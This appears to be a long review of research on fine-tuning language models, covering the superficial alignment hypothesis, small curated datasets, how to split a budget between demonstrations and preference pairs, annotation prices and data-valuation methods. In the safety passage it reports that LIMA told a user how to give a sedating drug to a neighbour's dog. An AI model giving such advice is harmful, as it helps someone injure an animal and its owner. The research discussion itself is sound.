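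Lin and colleagues then tried to set that direction with a prompt, a method they named URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contains general instructions and three worked examples. They modelled the sample answers on ChatGPT's, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where suitable and a short summary. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to 200 risky prompts for safety. The table gives the average of the six scores, each out of 5.

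| Pretrained model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Chat version from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger pretrained models did better with three examples in the prompt than after their developers' own fine-tuning. But the examples copied ChatGPT's style and OpenAI's models scored the answers, so some of the gain may come from the scoring favouring that style. Human annotators agreed with the GPT verdicts in 88% of pairwise comparisons, though people may also favour it. GPT-4 scored factuality without known answers to check against, and the evidence on longer conversations was a case study. Lin and colleagues found URIAL weak at mathematics and code, and they say training may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents that act on a user's behalf.

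The hypothesis would be less plausible if performance kept rising with more examples long after the model's style had stopped changing, or if fine-tuning gave a model abilities that no prompt could draw out of it beforehand. The experiments behind the hypothesis would also be much weaker evidence for it if raters turned out to be rewarding style.

### When someone checks the answers

That last worry was justified. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, so their data was large and model-written. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

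The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the trained model did so 81% of the time, up from 13%, and GPT-4 judged 98% of its answers authoritative in tone. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the trained model gave a well-organised, confident explanation that was completely wrong. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to exact-match scoring, which penalises chatty answers, but the models did not improve on coding or general-knowledge tests either.

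Gudibande and colleagues agree with the hypothesis's central idea, that abilities come mainly from pretraining. They found that a larger pretrained model helped much more than extra imitation data. But their results weaken the evidence from LIMA and URIAL, which relied on the kind of rating that missed these errors. Narrow data did help, and 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the same model's score from 20% to 27%.

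A more direct challenge came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained Llama and Mistral models on sets of increasing size, up to 10,000 examples, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve must eventually flatten, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it had not done so at 1,000 examples. GPT-4o was used to sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics.

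Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's own 1,000 examples. This model solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, whereas the same model trained on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to these problems, using the judging prompt from LIMA. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate maths-trained model 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, it mostly favoured the maths-trained model, so its judgements were unreliable but not consistently wrong.

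The same figures are evidence that small sets can work, since 1,000 examples were enough to triple the score when they matched the task. But 1,000 good general examples will not bring out every ability a user might need.

The models also did not seem limited to facts from pretraining. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3's training data ended and put the relevant event in the prompt. The pretrained model answered 34% of two-step questions about the events correctly, compared with 71% for a version already trained on other multi-step questions. The trained version had learned to make better use of new facts, although supporters of the hypothesis could argue that the pretrained model already had this skill.

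That ambiguity is the starting point for Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that critics and supporters have been using words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them, and they propose to measure program length instead:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

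This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use the model's weights $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, a small add-on to the network, or a compressed training set with the code to train on it. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance.

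By this measure, a power law in the number of examples is not an objection, because even 10,000 examples are tiny compared with the pretraining data. But in the same experiments, reaching the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. The definition also sets no cut-off for what counts as short, which makes the claim hard to refute. And it counts only the finished program, not the data or searching used to find it, so a short program doesn't mean that a few examples would have been enough.

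### Small sets for mathematical reasoning

In early 2025, two groups got large gains in mathematics from about 1,000 examples each, although mathematics had looked like the clearest case against small sets. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with detailed solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard school competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model on 114,000 examples from another collection gave 50.2%. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same starting model on 1,000 questions and reached 50.0%, up from a starting score they reported as 26.7%. The two papers' scores for the starting model differ by 10 points, so small differences on this test are weak evidence.

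Both sets took more work to produce than their size suggests. Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of candidate problems, keeping those that strong reasoning models often failed, and selected solutions from people and from AI models, including DeepSeek R1. Muennighoff and colleagues started from 59,000 questions, and a Google Gemini model wrote all the reasoning. DeepSeek obtained this kind of long, self-checking reasoning through reinforcement learning on a huge scale, so the small set passes on behaviour that took a lot of computation to produce. The starting model had also already been through its developer's post-training.

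Selection mattered a great deal in s1. Choosing 1,000 questions at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. Yet a DeepSeek model trained by SFT alone on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that.

The hypothesis gets some support here. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0%, which they attribute to weaker pretraining in mathematics. In s1, an automatic grader found only 53.6% of the training answers correct, and the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The model apparently learned to make long attempts and check its work often. This could be called a style, but it makes answers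 more accurate, so the line between style and ability is less clear than the hypothesis implies.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, criticised another claim in s1, that the model's accuracy rises steadily as it spends more tokens thinking. Wu found that most of this trend came from cutting the model's thinking short, which lowers accuracy at the low end of the token range. In the s1 paper, extending the model's thinking by adding the word "Wait" where it would have stopped raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems. Wu's criticism does not apply to the gain from the 1,000 examples.

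### Which behaviours a small set can fix

The evidence is strongest for format and tone, where a hundred examples or fewer often suffice. A small set can also change stance, though unevenly. In Solaiman and Dennison's test, average ratings rose from 3.04 to 4.23 out of 5 on relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 on political questions, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. As a side effect, the words the models most associated with women also changed, with "independent", but also "tomboy", replacing insults and body parts.

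It is less settled how few examples are enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that simple restyling of tokens accounts for much of the effect of training on safety and toxicity, though not for all of alignment. With URIAL's three examples, one of them a refusal, Llama-2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29. Eight examples raised it to 4.97 but lowered every other score. LIMA's training set had 13 examples with harmful or toxic requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it. None of these experiments used prompts adapted to get around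 a particular model's refusals, and Zhou and colleagues warn that an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

No experiment here shows a small general set making a model more factually accurate. Small sets made models better at difficult tasks only when the examples closely matched the task, and larger sets usually brought further improvement. Behaviour over long conversations is almost untested, since the best evidence is LIMA's twenty short chats. Zhou and colleagues caution that writing such examples takes a great deal of mental effort and is hard to scale up. None of these studies tried spending the same effort on preference labels instead.

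## Which buys more for the same budget, demonstrations or preferences?

Two studies made the comparison missing from the small-set experiments by fixing the total number of training examples and varying the split between demonstrations and preference pairs. The first was *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra and colleagues, 2025). Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) reused most of its data in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* to examine how much the exact split matters. Demonstrations worked best when there were only hundreds of examples, and mixtures with a larger share of preference pairs worked best with many thousands. Above about 5,000 examples, though, many mixtures performed almost equally well.

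### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues started from pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for one task at a time, first with SFT and then with DPO, on 100 to 20,000 examples in total. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget, so a budget of 10,000 examples at 25% meant 2,500 demonstrations followed by 7,500 preference pairs. The study took more than 1,000 training runs. To make that many runs practical, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

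| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts with their authors' own summaries | People's choices between two summaries | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's summary to a reference | Word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-L) |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated answer to each prompt | The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to a reference | Score from a reward model |
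| Instruction following | AI-written answers | AI-written answers with AI labels | Accuracy on IFEval, a test of obeying precise instructions | The same |
| School maths | GPT-4o's solutions, kept only if correct | A small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems | The same |

This study uses "demonstration" loosely, since nobody wrote answers specially for it. In the helpfulness task, people had to rate several answers before the researchers could pick the best one as a demonstration. The demonstrations therefore already contained the kind of judgement that preferences are supposed to supply.

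With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone beat every mixture. As budgets grew, the best mixtures contained more preference pairs, and the researchers suggest about three pairs per demonstration. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. The pattern was similar in smaller models and with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a preference method that learns from answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

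Some of SFT's early lead may come from the training settings. DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate, so it adjusted the model's weights less at each step. With 500 preference pairs, two passes in batches of 16 give only about 62 steps. DPO may therefore have trailed partly because this training changed the model too little to get the full benefit of the pairs.

The comparison of 5,000 with 20,000 examples has a different weakness in maths. Making 75% of the 20,000 examples demonstrations takes 15,000 demonstrations, but the problems came from the GSM8K training set, which Wang and colleagues put at about 7,500 examples. The larger set must therefore have included many problems more than once, with different solutions. A model probably learns less from a second solution to a familiar problem than from a new problem.

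### The cold start in mathematics

Preference training without demonstrations did badly, as one would expect if it mostly reweights answers the model already gives. The smaller models barely improved on any task. The larger ones eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly at maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations and the rest were preference pairs. Using 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs instead of 10,000 pairs improved results by 15–20% on maths benchmarks such as GSM8K. In instruction following, results improved more gradually as demonstrations were added.

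In one test problem, some boots cost $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The pretrained model answered only that the boots cost $200. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, it wrote numbered steps but ended by repeating one meaningless line. After 1,000 demonstrations and no pairs, it set out sensible steps but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and got $94. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs, it got the correct answer of $104.

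The researchers also read 50 answers from each model. The pretrained model often gave a bare number or phrase, even when told to give steps in a particular layout. DPO penalises moving away from that habit, and weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ helped slightly. Preference training alone encouraged longer answers, averaging 568 characters against 457 in the training data, but many rambled. When demonstrations came first, the average was 446.

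The 15–20% gain is over training on preferences alone. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that even the best mixture improved maths performance only modestly over SFT alone. The preferences-only run also relied indirectly on demonstrations, because the solutions in its preference pairs came from a Llama model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on 1,000 maths demonstrations.

Much of the demonstrations' contribution was a layout. Under GPT-4o's scoring guide, a wrong solution scored 3 out of 5 if it followed the layout perfectly and 2 if it didn't. The tests described the layout but included no worked examples. Three worked examples in a prompt can change a pretrained model's format, so adding them might have eased the cold start without any SFT, but the study did not include this condition.

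A theoretical model gives another reason why a low initial success rate slows reinforcement learning. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple learner making a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision, while reinforcement learning rewards the learner only if every decision is right. With six decisions, a learner that guesses at random earns a reward 1.6% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time earns it 26% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore stalls at first, and SFT shortens the stall. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained a real 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

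In their theory, the best split depends on the total budget and on how many errors the demonstrations contain, with more errors favouring reinforcement learning. But the budget is for computing, not annotation, and the rewards are always correct. The theory therefore supports the explanation of the cold start, but not any particular ratio of demonstrations to human preferences.

### Most splits come close to the best

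Wang and colleagues argue that looking for the single best split is a mistake, because several splits often perform almost equally well and the winner changes with the task and the model. They define a near-optimal region instead:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\varepsilon}(N,B)=\Big\{\,r\in[0,1]\;:\;P(N,r,B)\,\ge\,(1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'}P(N,r',B)\Big\}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the budget spent on demonstrations, $N$ is the size of the model, $B$ is the budget and $P$ is the score after training. The region contains every split that scores at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best score. If the best split gives 70% accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, any split that reaches 63% counts as near-optimal. The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters because many developers would care about those seven points.

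The researchers tested the same five splits as the earlier study, with up to 15,000 examples, and measured the range between the lowest and highest acceptable shares. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this range covered 55–75% of possible splits on most tasks at a tolerance of 10%. Five evenly spaced splits can only give widths in steps of 25 points, so these figures are averages over several budgets. A finer grid of nine splits gave similar results on two of the tasks. So did replacing DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an on-policy method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

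Using no demonstrations at all still did consistently worse, so the researchers left that option out of their analysis of prices. This agrees with the earlier finding on the cold start, although in maths both results come from the same preference pairs.

A wide region can mean the model gains equally from demonstrations and preferences, or that it gains little from either. On the helpfulness task, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before any training and about 2.3 at the larger budgets. Wang and colleagues suggest its region is wide partly because no split had much effect. The metric used to score summaries may also hide differences. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of online preference training vanished when ROUGE-L was the metric.

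The region was generally wider in larger models, but this depends on measuring tolerance as a percentage. A model with a higher best score can lose more points and still be within 10% of it. When the researchers allowed every Llama model to lose the same number of points in maths, the region for the 8-billion-parameter model shrank to a single split.

Near-optimal splits carry over from small models to larger ones. A developer can test five splits on the smallest model in a family, find those that perform within 5% or 10% of the best, and use the midpoint of their range for the larger model. In tests on models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split was near-optimal for the larger model 94.3% of the time with the 5% threshold and 97.1% with the 10% threshold. Near-optimal splits also carried over to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which the researchers tested only on maths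 and instruction following.

Splitting the budget evenly was less reliable than using a small model to choose the split. For Llama models on the helpfulness task, an even split was within 5% of the best only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for the split chosen with a small model.

With a budget of 10,000 examples, the search on the small model costs about $2 in computing. But to compare all five splits, a developer must already have 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs, twice the annotation budget. The method therefore saves computing, which Wang and colleagues treat as the minor cost. It suits developers who already own large datasets or can generate them cheaply, and is less help to someone deciding which human examples to pay for.

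### A few per cent of performance or four times the data

In the first study, a good split was worth four times as much data, while in the second most splits were about equally good. Both results can be true if extra data brings diminishing returns. Suppose performance grows with the number of examples, $D$, as $D^{1/b}$, the power law from the research on small sets. A split that scores 10% below the best then needs $(1/0.9)^b$ times as much data to match it. That is 1.7 times as much if $b$ is 5, about four times if $b$ is 13 and about eight times if $b$ is 20.

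These values of $b$ are only illustrations, but they show why the flattest part of the curve produces both findings. There, a worse split lowers performance only slightly, but making up the loss takes much more data. Someone who pays for each human example therefore has more reason to care about the split than someone who generates examples at a tenth of a cent each.

The studies do not corroborate each other on small budgets. Wang and colleagues leave budgets below 5,000 examples out of their main analysis because the results were noisy, with the ranking of splits changing from one budget to the next. In an appendix, they go down to 1,000 examples and find the same trends in weaker form, but they cite Raghavendra and colleagues for the claim that SFT alone is best at around 1,000. The evidence for budgets the size of a small curated set therefore still comes from one study, with one choice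 of training settings.

### Where the prices come from

So far a demonstration and a preference pair have each counted as one example, but Raghavendra and colleagues also compared them by price. For the maths task, a demonstration from GPT-4o cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. At those prices, 5,000 demonstrations and 15,000 labels would together cost about $28. For human work, they took prices of $0.50–1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference label from earlier papers.

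The price for human demonstrations comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which both budget studies cite for the cost of human annotation. *Dynabench* reports what it cost to create and check items for three benchmarks of language inference, in which a model judges whether one short text follows from another. The items cost about $0.50, $0.64 and $1.00 each, and none of these figures is a price for writing an assistant's answers. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) used the $0.50 figure as the price of a human-written instruction example, noting that it excluded costs such as designing the task.

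The $0.67 figure for a preference label is also an estimate, not a price anyone paid. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplied the average length of a Reddit post and two summaries, 304 words, by Google Cloud's advertised rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and any extra pay for experts. It also prices labels by length alone, so a hard ethical dilemma would cost less to label than a longer post about a broken laptop.

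Other estimates are higher. Lambert estimates that a human preference in 2026 costs around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than $0.01 for AI feedback. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of $1.30–1.55 per example, calculated by dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid crowd workers by the number of examples it collected.

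When people produce the data, computing adds little to the total cost. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 maths examples in about an hour, on hardware that rented for $1.75 an hour. That is roughly $0.0002 per example, although the paper gives $0.00001. The essay *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* makes a similar argument about the largest models.

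With AI-written data, computing is a larger share of the cost, which can change the best split between demonstrations and preferences. DPO takes two to three times as much computing per example as SFT. When Wang and colleagues measured the budget for the maths task in computing time, the near-optimal region shrank to a single split for the 1-billion-parameter model. Even for the 8-billion-parameter model, it covered only a quarter of the range at a tolerance of 10%.

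### What $1,000 buys

The table applies these prices to a $1,000 budget, with either three quarters or one quarter spent on demonstrations. The last row uses invented prices for a skilled professional who charges $60 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write an answer or four minutes to compare two.

| Price per demonstration and per label | $750 on demonstrations, $250 on labels | $250 on demonstrations, $750 on labels |
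|---|---|---|
| Human, $1.00 and $0.67 | 750 and 373 | 250 and 1,119 |
| Human, $0.50 and $0.67 | 1,500 and 373 | 500 and 1,119 |
| GPT-4o, $0.0023 and $0.0011 | 326,000 and 227,000 | 109,000 and 682,000 |
| Skilled professional, $20 and $4 | 37 and 62 | 12 and 187 |

At the published human prices, $1,000 buys between 1,100 and 1,900 examples. That is just above the point where SFT alone stops giving the best results, and well below the 5,000 examples at which Wang and colleagues consider the results stable, so the studies give little guidance on how to divide the money. At GPT-4o's prices, the same sum buys far more examples than either study used in any run, and the developer will probably run out of usefully varied examples to collect before the budget is spent.

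Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated their maths and instruction-following results for a range of relative costs, from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a preference to one costing a fifth as much. In most cases, after some initial SFT, extra money was better spent on preferences. Extra demonstrations were worthwhile mainly when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than preferences.

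Banerjee and colleagues tested what small budgets buy, but they compared human with AI-made preference data and did not vary the share of demonstrations. They used each preference pair twice, first for SFT on the chosen answer and then for DPO on the pair. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided reusing prompts this way because it had hurt results in early tests. Human pairs cost $1.30 each, so $1,000 bought 769. On the helpfulness task, training on pairs from HelpSteer3, the best of three human datasets, left the models' performance close to where it had started. Most of the benefit from AI-made pairs came within the first few hundred dollars.

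With $13,000 worth of human pairs, two of the three models overtook the best result from AI-made data on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. A language model judged all these results, and the three models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

Training on a small set of human examples could make a model worse. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B's summaries beat the reference 41% of the time. After training on 230 human pairs, that figure fell to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. The pairs came from a large public dataset and were not curated, so the result does not refute the experiments with 80 or 1,000 chosen examples. But it shows that buying several hundred human examples does not guarantee improvement.

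A label's price is also a poor guide to its value. Training on pairs inferred from Reddit votes, which cost nothing to label, made every model worse at the helpfulness task.

A good demonstration of social or ethical judgement would almost certainly cost more than a dollar. To answer the question about missing a friend's wedding, a writer has to consider how the friend will feel, whether she would accept the reason, and what the user may have left out. At the invented price of $20 each, the 80 answers that Solaiman and Dennison commissioned from a professional writer would cost $1,600.

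Preference labels also cost more when they require expertise. A crowd worker paid by the word might well choose a warm, vague apology over advice to phone and give the real reason. If only a skilled person can reliably tell which is better, $0.67 is too low a price for the label, just as $1 is too low for the answer. The ratio between the two prices might not change much, but the same budget would buy fewer examples of either kind. At the prices in the last row, $1,000 buys 50 demonstrations or 250 labels. The only direct evidence on budgets this small favours demonstrations when there are equal numbers of each, and it comes from maths, summaries, general help and following instructions. Neither study compared a few dozen expert answers with several hundred expert judgements.

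### Training for the test

In both studies, the training data closely matched the test. For example, models trained on school maths problems were tested on school maths problems. Developers of a general assistant need training examples to carry over to requests nobody anticipated, and Wang and colleagues say they do not know whether their near-optimal splits would hold in that case.

The best balance of demonstrations and reinforcement learning may depend on how the model is tested. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided eight passes of training on DNA and RNA tasks between SFT and reinforcement learning in different proportions. More SFT gave better results on tests that resembled the training data. On unfamiliar tests, one to three passes of SFT followed by a larger number of reinforcement learning passes generally did best. The study varied passes through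 the data, not the number of examples, and its tasks are very different from conversation. But if the same holds for assistants, tests that resemble the training data will overstate how useful demonstrations are in practice.

Raghavendra and colleagues used only fixed sets of preferences. Wang and colleagues used fresh answers in their GRPO runs, but the rewards came from automatic checks or reward models, and their price analysis covered only DPO. Neither study measured what it would cost to keep people labelling a model's new answers as the model changed.

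No task in either study tested social reasoning. Helpfulness came closest, but the scoring was crude in ways that could miss it. One study asked GPT-4o a general question about which answer was more helpful and harmless, and Wang and colleagues used a reward model built on GPT-2, a 2019 model. A mixture that taught a model to recognise when someone wants sympathy instead of advice might not have raised either score.

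## Can the value of a single example be measured?

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out in *What is your data worth?* that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. The budget results therefore don't establish a fixed exchange rate, such as "one demonstration is worth many preference labels".

Someone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know the marginal value of an example, which is the gain on a stated measure from adding one more example to the data already used. This can be very different from the average value, which is the gain from a whole set divided by the number of examples.

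### How the exchange rate moves

Suppose a model's advice scores 20 out of 100 before fine-tuning, and training produces these invented results:

| Data already used | Score | Gain from 100 more demonstrations | Gain from 100 more preference pairs | Pairs worth one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 demonstrations | 40 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 52 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

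A demonstration is worth 20 preference pairs at the start, but only a quarter of a pair after 1,000 demonstrations. The first 1,000 added 32 points, an average of 0.032 each, but the next hundred add only 0.005 each, so a developer who relied on the average would overestimate the next gain more than sixfold.

An example's measured value also depends on the unit used. After the first 100 demonstrations, another demonstration is worth two labels. At the skilled professional's invented prices of $20 per demonstration and $4 per label, it costs as much as five labels, so labels are the better buy. At the published prices of $1.00 and $0.67, it costs as much as 1.5 labels, so the demonstration is the better buy. Hours give a different ratio from dollars whenever writers and labellers earn different wages. Counting tokens instead of examples can reverse a comparison, since LIMA's 1,000 answers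 contained more text than InstructGPT's nearly 13,000 demonstrations.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest way to value one example is to train with and without it. If $V(D)$ is the score after training on dataset $D$, the leave-one-out value of example $i$ is $V(D)-V(D\setminus\{i\})$.

Leave-one-out fails when examples overlap, and *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) uses exact duplicates to illustrate the problem. Suppose a training set has three demonstrations. Two give nearly the same answer to the question about missing a friend's wedding, and the third comforts a bereaved colleague. Either wedding answer alone raises the score by 14 points, and adding the other has no further effect. The condolence answer always adds 6 points. Leave-one-out gives each wedding answer a value of zero because the other is still in the set, even though removing both would lower the score by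 14 points.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages an example's contribution over every possible set of other examples:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

This is equivalent to adding the $n$ examples one at a time, retraining after each, and averaging each example's gain over all possible orders. A wedding answer adds 14 points when it comes before the other wedding answer and nothing when it comes after, so its value is 7. The condolence answer's value is 6, and the three values sum to the full gain of 20.

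Calculating an example's value exactly can require training a model on every subset of the data. For LIMA's 1,000 examples, the number of subsets has 302 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated values by adding examples in randomly sampled orders, stopping once the gains became negligible. In one experiment, they valued the records of 1,000 patients for a small model that predicted cancer. When they removed the least valuable records and retrained the model, its predictions improved.

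Repeated retraining takes far more compute with a language model. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), valuation methods for these models rely on approximations or on substitute scores that need no training. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) assigns values to whole sources of preference data, not to single pairs.

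Even exact Shapley values can be a poor guide to choosing data. In the example above, the two wedding answers have the highest values but together score 14, while one wedding answer and the condolence answer would score 20. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain that what an example is good for cannot be summarised in a single number. Three examples can form seven training sets, each with its own score, but they have only three Shapley values. Choosing the examples with the highest values can therefore fill a training set with duplicates and do no better than choosing at random. The researchers instead value each example separately for every test question, then give less credit for questions that the chosen examples already cover.

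### LESS and estimates from gradients

Influence methods estimate an example's effect without retraining for each one. They use the gradient of its loss, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the model's weights. If $z$ is a candidate demonstration and $z'$ is an example of the ability a developer wants, one small training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on $z'$ by approximately

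$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z),\,\nabla\ell(z')\big\rangle$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this idea to select demonstrations from a pool of about 270,000, in four steps:

1. They briefly fine-tuned a model on a random 5% of the pool and saved a copy after each of four passes. When they skipped this step, the selected data did barely better than a random sample.
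2. For every demonstration in the pool, they calculated the weight change it would cause in each saved copy, and compressed the result to 8,192 numbers.
3. They compared these numbers with the gradients of a few examples of the target ability. They measured only whether the directions matched, because short answers have larger gradients and would otherwise have dominated.
4. They trained a new model on the top-scoring 5%, about 13,500 demonstrations.

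LESS selected examples more by the kind of reasoning they required than by surface features such as language. Given a Bengali question about a passage, it selected an English example of the same task, while two simpler methods selected Bengali examples of other tasks.

Xia and colleagues tested LESS with three models on three benchmarks. Training on the 5% of demonstrations that LESS selected beat training on a random 5% in all nine cases, by between 0.6 and 3.7 points, and beat training on the full pool in five. But the method needs more data than the 5% figure suggests, because all 270,000 demonstrations had to exist before LESS could choose among them. Calculating the gradients also took 48 hours on one A100 processor. LESS reduces the compute needed to train on an existing collection, but these results don't show how few demonstrations someone needs to write.

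The target examples, which numbered between 9 and 285 depending on the benchmark, were useful for finding other examples, but training on them directly drastically reduced performance.

Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that LESS treats values as additive, so it gives two duplicates equally high scores, as if the second would help as much as the first. And a lower loss on the target examples does not always mean more correct answers.

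Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested that last point in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They ranked a pool of demonstrations by similarity to the target examples, divided the ranking into ten bands, and trained a model on 500 from each band. Of the three similarity measures they compared, only LESS's gradients reliably predicted the loss on the target examples. Yet in the closest band, a simpler text-similarity measure gave better test results than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

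LESS's advantage over random selection was largest with small numbers of demonstrations and generally shrank as the number approached 10,000. With a different pool of demonstrations, simpler measures matched or beat LESS on the tests. *LESSER* (2026), a version that needs less computation because it uses gradients from only the model's output layer, often beats random selection too.

### Quality filters and random samples

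Other methods try to measure quality without reference to a particular task. AlpaGasus and Deita, which appeared soon after LIMA, used language models' judgements of quality to pick a small subset of a larger collection. Later comparisons support the idea that a subset can be enough. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation.

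But the same comparison found that no filter was consistently best. Deita did better than a method called IFD on a reasoning benchmark and worse on AlpacaEval, which is judged by an AI. IFD favours demonstrations whose answers remain hard to predict even when the model is given the question.

How valuable examples appear can depend heavily on the benchmark. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose 326,000 demonstrations from a pool of 5.8 million. Compared with a random sample balanced across sources, selecting with IFD raised the AlpacaEval score from 43.2 to 57.4, but lowered the score on SQuAD, which tests finding an answer in a passage, from 87.9 to 17.0. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would conclude that IFD had found unusually valuable examples.

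Random selection is hard to beat. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found in *Chasing Random* that popular selection methods often failed to beat it consistently, and that selection could cost more than training on everything. In Ivison and colleagues' large experiment, only two methods averaged better than the balanced random sample. The better of the two, RDS+, picks demonstrations that resemble target examples in the model's internal representations. It also beat a mixture curated by people, by 50.9 to 49.5. On a smaller pool of 200,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 46.4, the selection method LESS 44.2, and balanced random selection 42.2.

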